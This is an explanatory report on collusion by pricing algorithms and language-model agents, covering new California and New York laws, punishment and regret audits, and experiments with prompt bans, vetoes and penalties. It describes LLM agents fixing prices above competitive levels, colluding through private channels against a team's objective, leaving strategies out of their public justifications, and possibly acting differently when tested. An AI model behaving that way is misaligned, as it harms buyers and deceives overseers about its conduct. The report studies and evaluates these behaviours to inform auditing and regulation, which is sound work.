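Courts now disagree about shared pricing software. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Signals Increased Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Pricing in Willow Bridge Decision* reports that in summer 2026 another appeals court, the Third Circuit, revived claims against casino-hotels in Atlantic City. Meanwhile, the Justice Department proposed a settlement with Willow Bridge, a large apartment manager, and said it needed no evidence of direct communication between landlords. The proposed settlement also bars Willow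 Bridge's own pricing software from using another company's private data.

### Two new state laws

California and New York have each changed what a claimant has to show. California's AB 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026, defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price (California Legislature, *AB-325 Cartwright Act*, 2025). The law prohibits using such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also prohibits using or distributing one while coercing somebody else to adopt its recommendations. Alston & Bird (2025) point out that the law makes no exception for public data.

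The change to court procedure may matter more. A claimant under California's competition law now only has to allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible, and doesn't have to allege facts that tend to exclude the possibility that the firms acted independently. Since parallel prices nearly always leave that possibility open, more claims should survive long enough for claimants to obtain the firms' internal records, though claimants still have to prove the conspiracy.

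An early draft would also have banned pricing algorithms that use competitors' private data. Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard, Creates Uncertainty on Coercive Uses* (2025) interprets the removal of that ban as a sign that lawmakers feared discouraging innovation. As enacted, the law does not seem to cover separate learning programs. If two shops subscribe to the same language-model pricing service, and it uses rivals' posted prices, they may well be using a common pricing algorithm, but they are not breaking this law unless there is a conspiracy or coercion.

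New York's law covers only rented homes and has applied since 15 December 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *New York's prohibition on algorithmic rental pricing programs goes into effect* (2025). The summary of New York State Senate's *A1417* (2025) describes a ban on helping landlords agree not to compete, including by licensing software that "performs a coordinating function" among them. A second rule applies to the landlords. Its opening words, quoted in Rosen's *Algorithmic Pricing* (2025), say it "shall be considered an unlawful agreement" for a landlord to set rents in the prohibited way knowingly or with reckless disregard. The law therefore treats a landlord's use of such software as the agreement, so nobody has to prove that the landlords separately agreed with each other.

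### Should the law still require an agreement?

One reason to keep the requirement is that firms need to know in advance what is illegal. A manager can avoid phoning a competitor, but can't easily tell whether a price that follows the competitor's is competition or collusion. Penalising high parallel prices could also punish firms for responding quickly to rivals, which benefits buyers when a rival cuts its price. Such penalties would also be impractical, because a judge can hardly order a firm to ignore its rivals.

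That objection is weaker for software. The RealPage judgment specifies which data a company's program may use and how old the data must be. A similar order about a manager's thoughts would make little sense. The requirement is also harder to defend for software if it exists mainly to provide evidence. Judges can't see a mutual understanding in two managers' heads, so they look for the communication that produced it. But a firm can keep a copy of its pricing program, and investigators can examine or test the copy. Communication is also a less reliable sign of an understanding when agents can hide messages in ordinary text.

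A price affects buyers the same way whether or not sellers communicated to reach it. But if the law dropped the requirement that sellers communicated, courts would have to define an excessive price, which would make them price regulators. New York avoids this by prohibiting a specific practice, which gives landlords a clear rule but doesn't cover programs that learn independently of each other.

Another proposal is to certify agents before they may make market decisions. A regulator would test an agent in simulated markets and refuse approval if prices settled too high. Buyers then wouldn't have to pay those prices while a court looked for an agreement. It is hard to decide what the certificate should cover, because Fish and colleagues' agents charged different prices depending on their own prompt and their rival's. A certificate for the model alone would therefore mean little, and one for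 the model, prompt and memory together might lapse whenever the seller edited an instruction. Some models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

A regulator could more easily require agents to keep the records a later audit would need. This would still burden small sellers, but it wouldn't require predicting every rival the agent might meet.

### Looking for rewards and punishments

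Harrington proposes prohibiting certain pricing programs instead of certain conversations. An investigator would read the program's code or, if that was unhelpful, feed it invented price histories and see what prices it set. Either method could show that the program would punish cheating, which the market record may not show because nobody cheats when collusion succeeds.

In the example of the two sellers whose good costs 20 to make, an investigator gives one program a history in which both charged 60, and it charges 60 again. The investigator then changes the rival's last price to 55, and the program charges 20. If the rival stays at 55, a seller that cares only about this round should charge 54 and earn 1,564. Charging 20 earns nothing, so its most likely purpose is to punish the rival for cutting its price. Charging 54 would have been a sign of only ordinary competition.

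Real programs are rarely that clear, so Harrington suggested using simulations to decide what to ban. Researchers would train many programs in artificial markets and look for features that appear when prices end up high but not when they end up competitive. They would then test how banning those features affects prices.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's experiment showed that a drop in price after a rival's cut is not enough by itself to establish collusion. The investigator also has to calculate whether the drop would make undercutting unprofitable.

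The amount of testing an investigator needs to do also depends on the program. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners had only 225 possible situations, so an investigator could check every one. A language-model agent that reads the last 100 rounds could receive 225 to the power of 100 different price histories, not counting its own notes. An investigator can only test a sample of these and might miss the few that trigger a punishment.

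### Auditing the price record

An auditor can also check whether a program's prices made sense for a seller competing on its own, without examining how the program works. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a statistical test for this. It measures regret, which is how much more a seller would have earned by pricing differently against the same record of its rivals' prices.

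Suppose a seller's record covers ten rounds in the same market, with prices in whole numbers:

| Rounds | Seller's price | Rival's price | Earned per round | Best price for those rounds | It would have earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60 | 60 | 800 | 59 | 1,599 |
| 6 | 29 | 30 | 639 | 29 | 639 |

The seller earned 7,034 in total. The simplest test, best-in-hindsight regret, compares this with what the best single price would have earned over all ten rounds. A price of 59 would have won every sale in the first four rounds and none in the other six, earning 6,396. A price of 29 would have earned 6,390. No fixed price would have earned more than 7,034, so the seller passes.

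Calibrated regret is a stricter test. For each price the seller used, the auditor checks whether a different price would have earned more in those same rounds. Replacing 29 gains nothing, but replacing 60 with 59 gains 799 in each of four rounds, or about 320 per round over the whole record. Those four were the rounds when both sellers charged the monopoly price. The simpler test missed this forgone profit because the seller did well in the other six rounds.

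*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) gives another reason for the stricter test. It shows that an opponent can manipulate programs that pass only the simpler test into charging prices above the competitive level. If no seller has calibrated regret, by contrast, each is choosing the best price it can for a single round, given what its own price suggests about the other sellers' prices.

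The calculation holds the rival's prices fixed, so a seller's regret doesn't depend on why it failed to undercut. A seller that stays at 60 to avoid a price war has the same regret as one that never learned that 59 would earn more. The audit can therefore identify high prices that aren't sustained by punishment, which Harrington's test would allow.

Surprisingly, the planner in Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' model would also fail this audit, while the learner would pass. In this market, the learner charged about 60 and had almost no regret, because no other price would have earned it more against the planner's random prices. The planner earned about 589 per round but could have earned 1,599 by charging 59 against a rival at 60, so it would fail by about 1,000 per round. The audit deliberately ignores any claim that the learner would soon have lowered its price too, because a rival's reaction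 is what usually keeps prices high.

### What an auditor needs to know

In the table above, the auditor knows exactly what 59 would have earned. Usually nobody knows this unless the seller sometimes charged 59. The first version of the audit therefore required sellers to give every price some chance in every round. Hartline and colleagues point out that a good pricing program can collect the data it needs to pass. But giving each of 50 prices a 1% chance would use up half of all rounds on experiments.

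Rare prices also take a long time to assess. Suppose charging 59 earns 1,599 half the time and nothing otherwise. An auditor would need roughly 1,000 trials of that price to estimate its average profit with a standard error of 25. If the program has a 1% chance of charging 59 in each round, that takes about 100,000 rounds, which is about 69 days for a program that changes its price every minute and more than 11 years for one that changes it hourly. A better statistical method might need fewer rounds, but a hotel that sets one price a day would still be hard to audit this way.

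The 2025 version drops the requirement to try every price. The auditor uses the highest calibrated regret consistent with the data, which Hartline and colleagues call pessimistic calibrated regret. Suppose a seller has only charged 60 and has sold 20 units each round. These sales would fit a market in which charging 59 would have doubled them, so the seller fails the audit. If the seller had tried 59 often enough and still sold about 20 units, the auditor could rule that market out. Hartline and colleagues prove that any other method that reliably catches sellers with lasting regret must fail at least as many sellers as theirs does.

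The auditor also needs the seller's costs, because a high price looks reasonable if the good is expensive to make. In the four rounds at 60, undercutting would be unprofitable only if each unit cost at least a little over 58. A seller whose true cost is 20 would have to greatly overstate it to make the price look reasonable, but a smaller lie might be enough where products differ and undercutting wins fewer customers.

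Bad pricing also produces regret. A shopkeeper who leaves the price at 60 for months while a rival charges 30 will fail the audit, though nobody has colluded. Hartline and colleagues suggest that their approach could support a per se rule, under which a seller that failed would be liable without evidence of intent. This would amount to a legal duty to price competently, which might be reasonable for large firms that buy pricing software but harsh for the shopkeeper.

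### Teams with a common objective

Both tests assume that agents are supposed to compete. In a team that is supposed to cooperate, an auditor has to find members that are working for each other instead of for the team. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents an auditing system for such teams and defines collusion as a subset of agents coordinating to steer the team away from its intended objective.

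In one of their tasks, agents represent software engineers and each claims a job. The team earns more points for finishing more jobs and more important ones, and loses points when a job doesn't suit the engineer or two agents claim the same one. Because the researchers wrote the scoring rule, they can calculate the best possible score and how far the team fell short of it. The agents talk over several rounds but choose only once, so no agent can be holding back for the sake of a later task.

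A second measure, coalition advantage, shows who bore the loss. For each agent, the researchers calculate how much more it could have earned by choosing differently while the others' choices stayed the same. If two agents with a private channel could each have earned 1 point more and the other four could each have earned 3 points more, the coalition's advantage is 3 − 1 = 2.

An auditor needs to measure both the overall result and any advantage to a coalition. In a hospital task, Nakamura and colleagues told some agents to favour their coalition without harming the overall result. When the coalition included the agent that distributed supplies, it usually gained an advantage while the hospital's total loss stayed at the normal level, so an auditor who checked only the total would have missed the advantage.

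In the main experiment, the researchers gave two agents a private channel without suggesting any use for it. They ran nineteen models on the same ten randomly generated problems, with and without the channel, and had GPT-5.4 score the messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

| Effect of adding a private channel | Average change (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Collusion score for the messages | +0.51 (0.35 to 0.71) |
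| Coalition advantage from the actions | +0.31 (−0.52 to 1.19) |

The messages looked more collusive, but the agents' gains did not reliably change. Eleven of the 19 models had a higher coalition advantage with the channel, but about half would by chance even if the channel had no effect. According to the paper's abstract, most models show a propensity to collude, but according to its statistical analysis, the result was mainly attempted collusion in the agents' messages.

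Agents that intended to collude didn't always succeed. Nakamura and colleagues told two agents running on the Kimi-K2 model to maximise their joint reward. The agents planned together but gained little, even when they chose first, and passed over better options that were available to them.

A coalition's advantage can also grow with little change in its message score. In a follow-up with 50 problems, the channel raised GPT-4.1-mini's coalition advantage by 2.18 (0.07 to 4.30), while its message score rose by only 0.13. The researchers treat this result as exploratory because they chose the model after it had already shown a large effect.

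Two agents can raise their coalition advantage without making anyone else worse off. For example, they can use their channel to avoid claiming the same job, which reduces their own missed gains. Nakamura and colleagues give a message that proposes avoiding duplicates as an example of unprompted collusion, but a good colleague would do the same. They acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having more room to communicate.

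The message scores are also uncertain. Three people rated 36 conversations to check GPT-5.4's scores. Its ranking agreed fairly well with theirs on whether collusion had occurred (0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement), but less well on whether agents were trying to tamper with others' decisions (0.37). The method also requires the auditor to know which agents might be in the coalition, and real colluders would have no reason to reveal that.

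### Where the tests disagree

The table applies the market tests to cases from earlier sections, assuming complete records. "Flagged" means that the test would count against the agents.

| Case | Agreement requirement | Reward and punishment | Regret audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers agree to charge 60, then undercut each other down to 20 | Flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged |
| Separate programs learn to punish price cuts | Not flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
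| Programs never learn that undercutting is profitable | Not flagged | Not flagged | Flagged |
| A planner takes advantage of a learner | Not flagged | Not flagged | Only the planner flagged |
| Two reviewers earn points for matching and accept everything | Outside competition law | Not flagged | Not flagged |

The reviewers pass the regret audit because they already earn every available point. An auditor would expose them by comparing their verdicts with the team's real objective, as in Nakamura and colleagues' method, but would first have to know which pieces of work were faulty, which is what the reviewers were supposed to find out.

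## What weakens price-fixing, and what does it cost useful cooperation?

Even before they can prove collusion, regulators and platforms can change the conditions that allow it, for example by keeping sellers from seeing each other's prices or by bringing in more competitors. But agents that help each other often depend on the same conditions.

The threshold for δ shows how close the connection can be. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, worked out what happens when an agent notices its partner's cheating only with probability ρ. If permanent punishment follows whenever it does notice, holding back is worthwhile if

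δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − C + ρ(C − N)).

When ρ is 1, this is the same threshold as before. In both running examples D − C equals C − N, so the right-hand side is 1/(1 + ρ). If agents notice half of all cheating, they need a δ of at least 0.67 instead of 0.5, and if they notice a quarter, they need at least 0.8. In these examples, hiding records raises the threshold for exchanging favours by the same amount as the threshold for fixing prices.

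Making later rounds less likely may even hurt helpful agents before it stops price-fixing. Under Dal Bó and Fréchette's stricter test, which allows for a partner that always defects, cooperation in the dilemma requires a δ (the chance of another round) of 0.6, while price-fixing requires only 0.5. If a platform cut that chance from 90% to 55%, mutual help would become too risky to start, but the sellers could still fix their price.

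Experiments with changing partners support the same conclusion. Arslan and colleagues' pricing agents earned less when their partners kept changing. The models in CoopEval also cooperated less when their partners changed, even though each could see its new partner's record.

### Differences in patience and information

Firms may already differ in ways that make collusion harder. One may want quick profits while its rival plans years ahead, or one may pay for better market data. Keppo and colleagues tested such differences in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used, where the one-shot equilibrium price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. Their agents ran on a small DeepSeek model that anyone can download. Each game ended after 1,000 rounds, or earlier if the sellers' prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 consecutive rounds. They ran each version ten times.

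The researchers set an agent's patience by stating a discount factor (δ) in its prompt. Two agents with a δ of 0.95 settled at an average price of 1.80, which is 22% above the one-shot price. Two agents with a δ of 0 settled at 1.47. This is better evidence that later rounds affect language-model agents' behavior than Fish and colleagues had, since they told their agents only that earlier profit was preferable. However, a δ of 0 might just lead a model to give the textbook answer for a single round.

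When one agent was patient and the other was not, the average price was 1.62, or 10% above the one-shot price. In theory such a pair can't collude, because the threat of later punishment doesn't deter a seller that ignores the future. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient agent charged 1.65 and the impatient one 1.60. By a rough calculation, the impatient agent's best single-round response to 1.65 is about 1.55, but charging 1.60 gives up only about 1% of the profit. So the impatient agent behaved almost like an ordinary competitor, and prices stayed up mainly because the patient agent kept its price high.

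Unequal information lowered prices further. When one agent could see its rival's past prices and the other could see only its own results, the average price was 1.58, or 7% above the one-shot price. In the run described in detail, the agent with less information chose 1.60 early on and stayed there. The other tried higher prices, got no response, and settled at 1.55, just below its rival's price.

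Keppo and colleagues see this as support for restricting the data that competitors share, as the RealPage settlement does. But the fixed partners in Arslan and colleagues' study kept prices up even when prices were hidden, as did one of the mixed pairs in Bichler and colleagues' study.

The size of the effect also depends on the model. Keppo and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with GPT-5-mini, using five runs per version. Two patient agents charged 2.31, well above the monopoly price. As before, unequal patience and unequal information lowered the price, to 2.00 and 2.09 respectively, but it was still above the monopoly price in both cases.

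### More sellers

Keppo and colleagues also varied the number of patient sellers. They report price rises of 36%, 11% and 3% for three, four and five sellers, all measured against the one-shot price for two sellers. The one-shot price falls as sellers join the market, so the table recalculates each rise from the one-shot price for that number of sellers.

| Sellers | One-shot price | Monopoly price | Average price charged | Rise | Distance towards monopoly |
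|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 22% | 73% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 46% | 100% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 23% | 42% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 15% | 26% |

The figures for five sellers are too low, because their prices never settled and the researchers averaged only the lowest price in the final round. Even so, buyers paid less with four or five sellers than with two. They paid more with three, who charged the full monopoly price. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) also reports that all three commercial models it tested still colluded when there were three sellers.

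A third seller can lower the other two's prices even if it sets its own at random. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra repeated Fish and colleagues' experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, then added a seller that chose random prices around 1.47, the one-shot competitive price with two sellers. With the profit prompt, the two agents' average price fell from 1.73 to 1.33. An extra seller also lowers the competitive price, but only to about 1.38. The agents therefore charged less than was good for them, perhaps because they mistook the random low prices for those of a determined competitor. This is an early result, based on one model and seven runs per version.

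Human markets also provide evidence. Idowu and colleagues describe how France's three mobile operators avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth, Free Mobile, entered in 2012. The three then launched low-cost brands to protect their market share.

New competitors do little harm to cooperation between two agents. A third seller doesn't stop the first two from sharing a delivery van, though it does make a project harder if every seller has to contribute.

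### Sellers that use different models

It seems sensible to encourage sellers to use different models, since sellers that all use the same one may arrive at the same high price. Lee (2026) tested this in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, using the same kind of market with four sellers and inexpensive versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek. The agents had a short version of Fish and colleagues' profit prompt and could not exchange messages. Each combination of models had 20 runs of 200 rounds, and the results come from the last 50 rounds.

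When all four sellers used the same model, the profit index was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. GPT's index was negative because its sellers' average price of 2.62 was so far above the monopoly price of 2.05 that it drove customers away, not because the sellers were competing. In the mixed markets, two sellers used each model, except in the last row, where each seller used a different one.

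| Models in the market | Profit index | Average of the same models' own markets | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 2.08 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.82 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.56 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 2.06 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 1.55 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 1.55 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.41 |

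Overall, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than markets with one model. Gemini tended to raise the index, and Claude tended to lower it in markets without Gemini, but most of these differences are too uncertain to rely on individually. The drop in the market with all four models is the best supported.

Gemini's influence came from its opening price. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Prices fell during the first 30 rounds, and then both models nearly stopped changing them, so a market that started higher tended to stay higher.

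The model that kept the price up earned less than the one that undercut it. In the markets with Gemini and DeepSeek, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. By charging six cents less, DeepSeek reached a profit index of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for Gemini. Across all six pairings, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and Gemini more than GPT. A fine on whoever raised the price would therefore often fall on a seller that had gained relatively little.

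*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) treats punishment for undercutting as essential to a cartel, but this punishment was mostly missing. After round 30, when a rival undercut a Gemini seller, that seller lowered its own price in the next round only 22% of the time. For Claude sellers, the figure was 18%. If all four sellers charged the monopoly price, one could have raised its profit for that round by about 70% by dropping its price to 1.50. Hiding prices or making later rounds less likely would remove a threat of punishment that these sellers rarely used.

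Lee's results and those of Keppo and colleagues conflict less than they seem to. Keppo and colleagues mostly kept the model the same and changed the agents' goals or information, while Lee kept those the same and changed the model. When Keppo and colleagues paired a larger DeepSeek model with a smaller one, the average price was 1.78, almost the same as when both agents used the larger model, which fits Lee's results.

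The studies conflict on whether regulators should promote a variety of algorithms. Keppo and colleagues recommend it because a language-model agent and a Q-learner never settled on a shared high price. Their prices ended 2% above the one-shot price if the Q-learner had stopped learning and 8% above if it hadn't. Idowu and colleagues go further and recommend using models from different developers, based partly on an earlier version of that study. But a Q-learner differs from a language model far more than Gemini differs from Claude, and the market combining Gemini and Claude was the most collusive Lee tested.

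### Bans, with and without enforcement

The simplest measure is to tell the agents not to collude, but results are mixed. Garra warned agents in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market. With the profit prompt, the average price fell from 1.73 to 1.58, but six of seven runs still ended above the one-shot price. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, their price fell much further, from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above their cost of 1. This was far below the one-shot price, so the agents gave up profits they could have earned by competing normally.

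A ban had no reliable effect in a third experiment. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) repeated Lin and colleagues' experiment, in which firms often divided two products between them. It tested three models, in matching pairs and against each other, with 90 runs in each condition. One possible reason for the different result is that an agent can easily see how to obey a ban on high prices, but may not recognize that leaving a product to its rival could also be collusion.

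The researchers then added enforcement. A public document listed what firms could do, the penalties for breaking the rules, and how an offender could return to good standing. One program checked the market's results for signs of coordination, and another applied the penalties and kept a permanent record. Neither program changed the quantities the agents chose. Severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%.

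Such a rule could discourage useful behaviour, depending on how it detects collusion. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured collusion partly by how much firms specialised in one product, but specialising can also save money without harming buyers.

Someone can also check each price before it takes effect. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez compared three kinds of oversight in a two-seller market: recording the agents' actions, asking them once to revise a price, and vetoing prices. No method was best for every model. Vetoes brought Claude Sonnet 4 to the competitive price, while requests for revision pushed DeepSeek-Chat V3 below it. GPT-5.4 mini stayed above the competitive price under all three.

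The agents' notes suggest they interpreted the overseer's limit differently. GPT-5.4 mini treated it as a ceiling to stay just under, so its buyers would have paid roughly whatever the overseer allowed. DeepSeek went much further than the limit required, and Claude described the lower price as a discovery about the market. A veto therefore depends on someone choosing the right limit, which brings back the problem of having courts or regulators set prices.

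Overseers can't rely on the agents' explanations to detect price-fixing either. Anto and Vazquez found that agents sometimes wrote a strategy in their private notes but left it out of their public justifications, and that the notes were not always clear. An agent can also describe its pricing honestly without describing anything that looks like a conspiracy. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, GPT-5's stated reasoning closely matched what drove its prices, and those prices were still above the competitive level.

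### Making sellers pay for buyers' losses

An authority can make sellers pay for the harm from high prices instead of banning them. In Garra's version, a program estimated how much each seller had overcharged so far, multiplied this by the chance of detection, and subtracted the result from the seller's profit. The agents weren't told the formula, so they saw only that high prices earned less than expected. With the profit prompt, the average price fell from 1.73 to 1.51, and three of seven runs ended above the one-shot price. The payments averaged less than 5% of profits in the last 50 rounds.

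A penalty's effect on prices can depend on whether higher prices are more likely to be detected. Suppose an authority has a 50% chance of catching the two sellers in any round, whatever price they charge, and makes them repay everything above the competitive price of 20. Because their cost is also 20, this halves their expected profit at every price. A price of 60 is still the most profitable, and undercutting is no more attractive than before. If the chance of detection instead rises steadily from zero at a price of 20 to 100% at 60, the most profitable shared price falls to about 37. The chance of detection also rose with prices in Garra's experiment.

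Sellers can still share a van under such a rule, because they pay a penalty only if they overcharge buyers. But the authority has to know the competitive price. If the sellers' true cost is 30 and the authority believes it is 20, it will penalise them for charging the competitive price. Garra's program could calculate that price from the demand formula, which no real authority has.

Idowu and colleagues describe another test of penalties, in which Chica and colleagues (2024) penalised Q-learning platforms for charging more than the market average. Collusion nearly disappeared when the penalty was large enough. Two sellers that charge the same high price are both at the average, so the rule probably worked by discouraging anyone from raising prices first. The rule could also penalise a seller that charges more because its product is better.

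Like collusion itself, fines and bans work only if the offender expects to be around long enough for future losses to matter. A company can evade them by slightly retraining a banned agent and releasing it under a new name, so penalties have to apply to the owner as well as the agent.

### Rewarding the seller that breaks ranks

Platforms can reward sellers for cutting prices by steering buyers towards cheaper sellers. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest showed that this can destabilise collusion in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (2023), cited by Keppo and colleagues. They studied Q-learners, so their work does not establish how language-model agents would respond.

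A calculation in Calvano and colleagues' market shows that steering makes collusion harder to sustain, but patient sellers can still collude. Without steering, a δ of about 0.39 is enough to deter undercutting. With steering, the platform shows buyers only the cheaper seller and picks one at random if the prices match. At their most profitable shared price, the sellers then earn an average of about 28 each, while one that undercuts slightly earns about 55. Undercutting is much more tempting, but punishment is also harsher because a price war now drives prices down to cost. The δ needed to deter undercutting therefore rises only to 0.5.

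The platform could weaken the punishment by continuing to show the seller that cut its price first, even after the rival retaliates with a lower price. For a while, it would then be favouring the more expensive seller. Any steering also hides products that some buyers would have preferred even at a higher price. But it gives sellers more reason to work together to cut costs, because a seller with lower costs can afford the price that wins the display.

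Leniency programmes reward people who report a cartel. MAN revealed a European truck cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. The European Commission fined the other members a total of €2.93 billion in 2016. According to Idowu and colleagues, Banerjee proposed a version for pricing agents in 2023. The first seller to cut its price receives a guaranteed income, but only if its rivals then try to punish it.

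A guarantee of 800 per round would be enough to make undercutting safe for the sellers at 60. A seller that undercuts earns 1,599 at once and then at least as much per round as before, so a price war wouldn't leave it worse off. Both sellers know this, so neither can trust the other to stay at 60, and the price should fall without anyone having to claim the guarantee.

This is still a proposal, and it depends on sellers avoiding price cuts because they fear punishment. Lee's agents rarely retaliated, so protecting them from retaliation would change little. Two agents could also exploit the rule by colluding for a while and taking turns claiming the reward. If the rule rewards reports instead of price cuts, agents might falsely accuse their competitors. Such a rule may also miss a program that learned high prices by trial and error, because it may have nothing in its memory to report.

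### Separating harmful cooperation from useful cooperation

The table compares the measures. "Useful cooperation" means exchanging favours or sharing work in ways that don't gain at the expense of outsiders.

| Measure | Effect on price-fixing | Likely effect on useful cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Change partners often | Lowered profits in tests, mainly with Q-learners | Lowered cooperation in CoopEval |
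| Reward only the current round | Brought prices down to the one-shot level or below | Removes the reason to return favours |
| Hide past conduct | Usually lowered prices, but not always | Makes unreturned favours harder to notice |
| Add sellers | Lower prices with four or five, higher with three | Little effect on pairs, harder for large groups |
| Use different models | Depended on the models | Unknown |
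| Ban collusion in the prompt | Ranged from no reliable effect to prices near cost | Small if agents interpret the ban narrowly |
| Enforce public rules | Severe cases fell from 50% to 5.6% | May discourage efficient specialisation |
| Revise or veto prices | Depended on the model | Small if the limit is right |
| Charge for buyers' losses | Brought prices close to the one-shot level | Small if the competitive price is right |
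| Steer buyers to cheaper sellers | Weakened collusion among Q-learners | Rewards shared savings, but hides some products |
| Reward the first to break ranks | Untested on language-model agents | May make honest partners distrust each other |

The entries in the last column, except the one for changing partners, are based on reasoning because the pricing experiments included no useful cooperation that the measures could damage. Idowu and colleagues warn that harsh penalties for coordination could make agents too cautious to work together, but they don't measure how often this would happen. Researchers could test this by giving the same agents a market and a shared task, then applying each measure to both.

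Measures that remove later rounds or hide records are a poor way to limit price-fixing. When threats hold prices up, these measures weaken both price-fixing and mutual help. When high prices come from poor learning or from one seller's high opening price, they may not help buyers and still make it harder for agents to return favours. They make most sense where agents have no good reason to cooperate, such as rival bidders in a sealed auction.

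Charging sellers for buyers' losses and steering buyers to cheaper sellers are more selective, because they depend on what happens to outsiders, not on whether agents are cooperating. Two sellers who share a van and pass some of the savings on to buyers do well under both measures. But a measure meant to protect outsiders can still do harm. For example, the reward Luo, Fu and colleagues gave reviewers for insisting on evidence led them to reject much more good work.
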